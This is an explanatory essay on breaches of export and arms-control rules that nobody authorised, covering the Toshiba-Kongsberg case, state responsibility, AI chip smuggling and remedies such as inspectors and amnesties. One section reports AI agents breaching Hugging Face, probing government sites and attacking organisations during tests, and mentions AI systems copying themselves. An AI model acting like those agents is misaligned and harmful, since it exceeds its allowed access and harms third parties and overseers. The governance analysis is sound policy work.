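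During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to communist countries through a committee called COCOM. This was export control rather than arms control, but it raised the same problem of firms breaking rules that their governments had accepted.

Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union eight computer-controlled machines for shaping ship propellers. It sold four in 1981 for $17.4 million and four more in 1983 for $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Smoother propellers make submarines quieter and harder to track. COCOM banned the sale of such machines, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model for civilian use. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied the computers under a similarly false description.

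The company had refused a Soviet request for such machines in the 1970s, then watched a French competitor apparently take the order. When the Soviet buyers returned, the company's president told the export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, which summarises an investigation that Toshiba commissioned. The belief that a rival is cheating may have been a cause of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and it can evidently influence companies too.

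An employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to COCOM. The trade ministry's first inquiry failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story, while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. The police established the truth only after the allegations reached the press in March 1987.

By then the time limit for prosecuting the first machine sale had expired. In *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others*, the Tokyo District Court (1988) convicted the company and two managers over parts and software they supplied in 1984. It fined the company 2 million yen and gave the managers suspended prison sentences of ten months and one year. The first four machines had sold for about 4.1 billion yen, roughly 2,000 times the fine.

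The company suffered more from a one-year ban on exports to communist countries, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more, over three times what it had charged for all eight machines. Several executives also resigned, including two at the parent company. A government can therefore punish a firm severely without a conviction, though here the penalty came about six years after the first sale.

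### When a state is legally responsible

A state is responsible for the acts of every part of its government, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders, according to the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. Under this rule, the CIA's branch chief was acting for the United States even when he defied its president. A practical reason for such a strict rule is that other countries usually have no way to prove whether an official was following orders, as Spain's government argued in 1898.

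The rule for private firms is much narrower. A state is responsible for a firm's conduct if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, if the firm was using governmental powers the state had given it, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own. General support is not enough. The International Court of Justice, for example, found that American money and equipment for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did not make the United States responsible for everything the rebels did. Ownership is not enough either, so Kongsberg's sales did not automatically count as Norway's.

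Treaties can fill this gap by making governments promise to control what happens under their jurisdiction. South Korea's agreement with the IAEA covers nuclear material in all peaceful activities on its territory, so the country broke its reporting obligations whether or not ministers knew about the experiments. The AI agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted similarly requires each party to prohibit and prevent banned research. Under the Commission's rules, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when that event happens. If a treaty required only reasonable efforts, a government that had supervised its firms properly would be less likely to be in breach.

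Either kind of promise requires national laws that bind firms, and officials who check whether firms obey them. According to the National Academies, Japan had export laws, but its officials generally trusted companies to file truthful applications. That system had worked without major controversy for over three decades, so officials had little reason to doubt it until 1987.

### Accidents that leaders may find convenient

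A laboratory that breaks the rules on its own can look exactly like a state programme that the government plans to disown. Both may be small and secret, and ministers will deny knowing about either, so a denial is very weak evidence that the laboratory acted without orders.

Leaders may also prefer not to know about a breach. If the penalty for an unauthorised breach is lower, a leader can hint at what he wants and not ask how his subordinates do it. Toshiba Machine's president gave roughly this kind of order. A government can reduce its legal risk further by leaving the work to a private firm, because other states would then have to prove that it directed or controlled the firm.

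But not every breach is the government's decision. Suppose 50 firms and laboratories each have an independent 2% chance per year of an unauthorised breach. The chance of at least one breach is about 64% in the first year and 95% within three years. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why an agreement covering many firms has to survive some violations that no government ordered.

What a government does after a violation is discovered is better evidence of whether it ordered the violation than what it says. A state running a secret programme can dismiss a scientist at little risk, but letting inspectors interview staff, take samples and seal equipment could expose the rest of the programme. South Korea allowed all three in late 2004. This doesn't prove that ministers were unaware of the work in 2000, but it made it harder for them to continue it, which may have mattered more to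 the IAEA than establishing who had known.

### Companies, local officials and smuggled chips

Private companies lead AI development, so unauthorised breaches are likely to be a larger problem than they were with nuclear weapons. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established companies that generally obey the law, and rogue academics or other researchers with fewer resources. He expects the last group to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a fundamentally new method. A large company could do far more, and competitive pressure could lead it to cheat, much as it led Toshiba Machine to.

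Local officials may protect a company that violates an agreement because it brings jobs, investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed when the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed local officials. Local officials could protect a leading AI company in the same way, and the national government might then unknowingly give other countries false assurances.

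Chip smuggling already shows how firms can defeat a rule their own government wants to enforce. American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the controls do not themselves provide a way to check who ends up using the chips. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals living in California with sending Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years, according to *5G CATS* (2026).

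On 29 September 2026 federal prosecutors filed a larger case against Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian server company, and he was arrested two days later. Prosecutors allege that he sent more than $300 million of servers to China, including to the Chinese government, while telling manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order of 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million. The servers went to Kuala Lumpur, and soon afterwards a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official by email that all of them had gone on to China.

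At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers. With eight chips each, they would hold about 8,500 H100s, close to the 10,000 that would be enough for a serious violation of the draft AI agreement. The real number of H100s was probably lower, because some of the servers held less powerful chips. Still, if the charges are true, one company could have supplied most of the hardware for a covert AI project.

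Other cases suggest this was not an isolated scheme. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars of Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. He pleaded not guilty. Taiwan indicted nine people over similar exports that September, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. The US government has since said it will require licences for advanced-chip shipments to five more countries, with some exceptions, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports.

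A single smuggled shipment could also be an unauthorised breach of an AI agreement by one country and a clandestine violation by another. If the allegations against Lui are true, an American broke American law without his government's approval, while a foreign government knowingly bought the goods. In such cases, investigators have typically used shipping and payment records to trace the chips months or years later. By then a covert project could have finished a banned training run.

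### AI systems that nobody told to break the rules

In 2026 AI companies also discovered that their own systems had acted without authorisation. For example, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during a security test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

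On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer. A government that depends on companies to report such incidents may learn of them weeks after the company does, or later if the company is slow to notice them.

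No binding international limit on the development of advanced AI exists, so none of these incidents broke one. But they show that a future breach might begin without any government, company or even employee deciding to commit it. The threat of detection and punishment in Coe and Vaynman's model cannot deter a breach that nobody chose. Penalties could still encourage companies to supervise their systems more carefully, and governments to supervise the companies.

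A breach of this kind would become a clandestine violation only once somebody responsible knew about it and hid it. An agreement could therefore set a reporting deadline that starts when the breach is discovered. South Korea took about two months to tell the IAEA what its government says it discovered in June 2004. Two months would be far too long for an AI system that might copy itself or attack other computers. Enforcing the deadline would also require records that show when a company first knew of the breach, because otherwise the company could claim to have discovered it later than it did.

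### Remedies aimed at firms and agencies

The choice facing a manager who discovers a breach can be written as a simple comparison. Let D be the cost to him of reporting it, P the penalty if he hides it and others find out, and *q* the chance that they do. He has a selfish reason to report if

D < qP.

With a 30% chance of exposure and a penalty of 10, he is better off reporting only if he loses less than 3 by doing so. If the law punishes him equally whether he confesses or is caught, he gains nothing by reporting, even if exposure is certain. The remedies change different parts of this comparison.

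Resident inspectors raise *q*. They would have had a good chance of noticing the plutonium work in Seoul, because it took place in a facility already under safeguards. But they need access at all hours. When Soviet buyers visited Toshiba Machine, its engineers showed them only the machines' simple functions during the working day and demonstrated the full capabilities after the other staff had gone home. An inspector would also have struggled to find the CIA's toxins, which were in a vault of about eight by ten feet. Inspectors at AI companies would be more useful if they could see records of what the companies' systems had done, since an agent may act when nobody is watching.

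Whistleblower rewards also raise *q*, and they can bring in information from places that inspectors never visit. The man who exposed Toshiba Machine may have first tried to blackmail those involved, according to one account that King's College London reports. A lawful reward might have brought him to the authorities sooner. But his information achieved little until the police, who could search and question people, took over the case from the trade ministry.

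Personal liability raises P for the people who make the decisions, who might otherwise leave the company to pay the fine. The Tokyo court acknowledged that it would be unfair for only the two managers to suffer, because they had followed company instructions. To deter the people who give such orders, the law has to cover senior executives, and the time limit for prosecution has to be long enough for a well-hidden breach to be discovered. But people who fear prison also have more reason to burn documents. Personal liability is also hard to apply to a breach by an AI system, unless the law punishes executives for failing to supervise it.

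An amnesty for prompt disclosure lowers D. The CIA's experience suggests that an order to report past wrongdoing can help even without a formal amnesty, though slowly. In 1973 the agency's director, James Schlesinger, told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Colby repeated the message, and the first lead to the Fort Detrick work came in April 1975. In one part of his statement, Colby attributed that lead to the retired branch chief who had kept the toxin. Scher recommends that leaders who sign an AI agreement follow the precedent of Schlesinger's order.

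A company could also abuse an amnesty by breaking the rules, keeping what it had learned and then confessing. To prevent this, governments could exclude from it anyone who ordered the breach and require the company to hand over or destroy the results. That is easier with 200 milligrams of uranium than with an AI model, which the company could have copied before confessing. Under an AI amnesty, inspectors would therefore need to search for copies and check afterwards that the company was not using them.

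The same reasoning applies to governments. The IAEA board's mild response to South Korea gave other states some reason to report what their own laboratories had done, whereas Iraq had learned to expect more sanctions after each confession. The risk was that a government that had known all along might have escaped punishment. A treaty could limit that risk by being lenient only with states that report violations before anyone accuses them and then open the sites, staff and records to inspectors. South Korea would have met only part of that standard, because it reported the laser experiments voluntarily but admitted separating plutonium only after inspectors had found traces of it.
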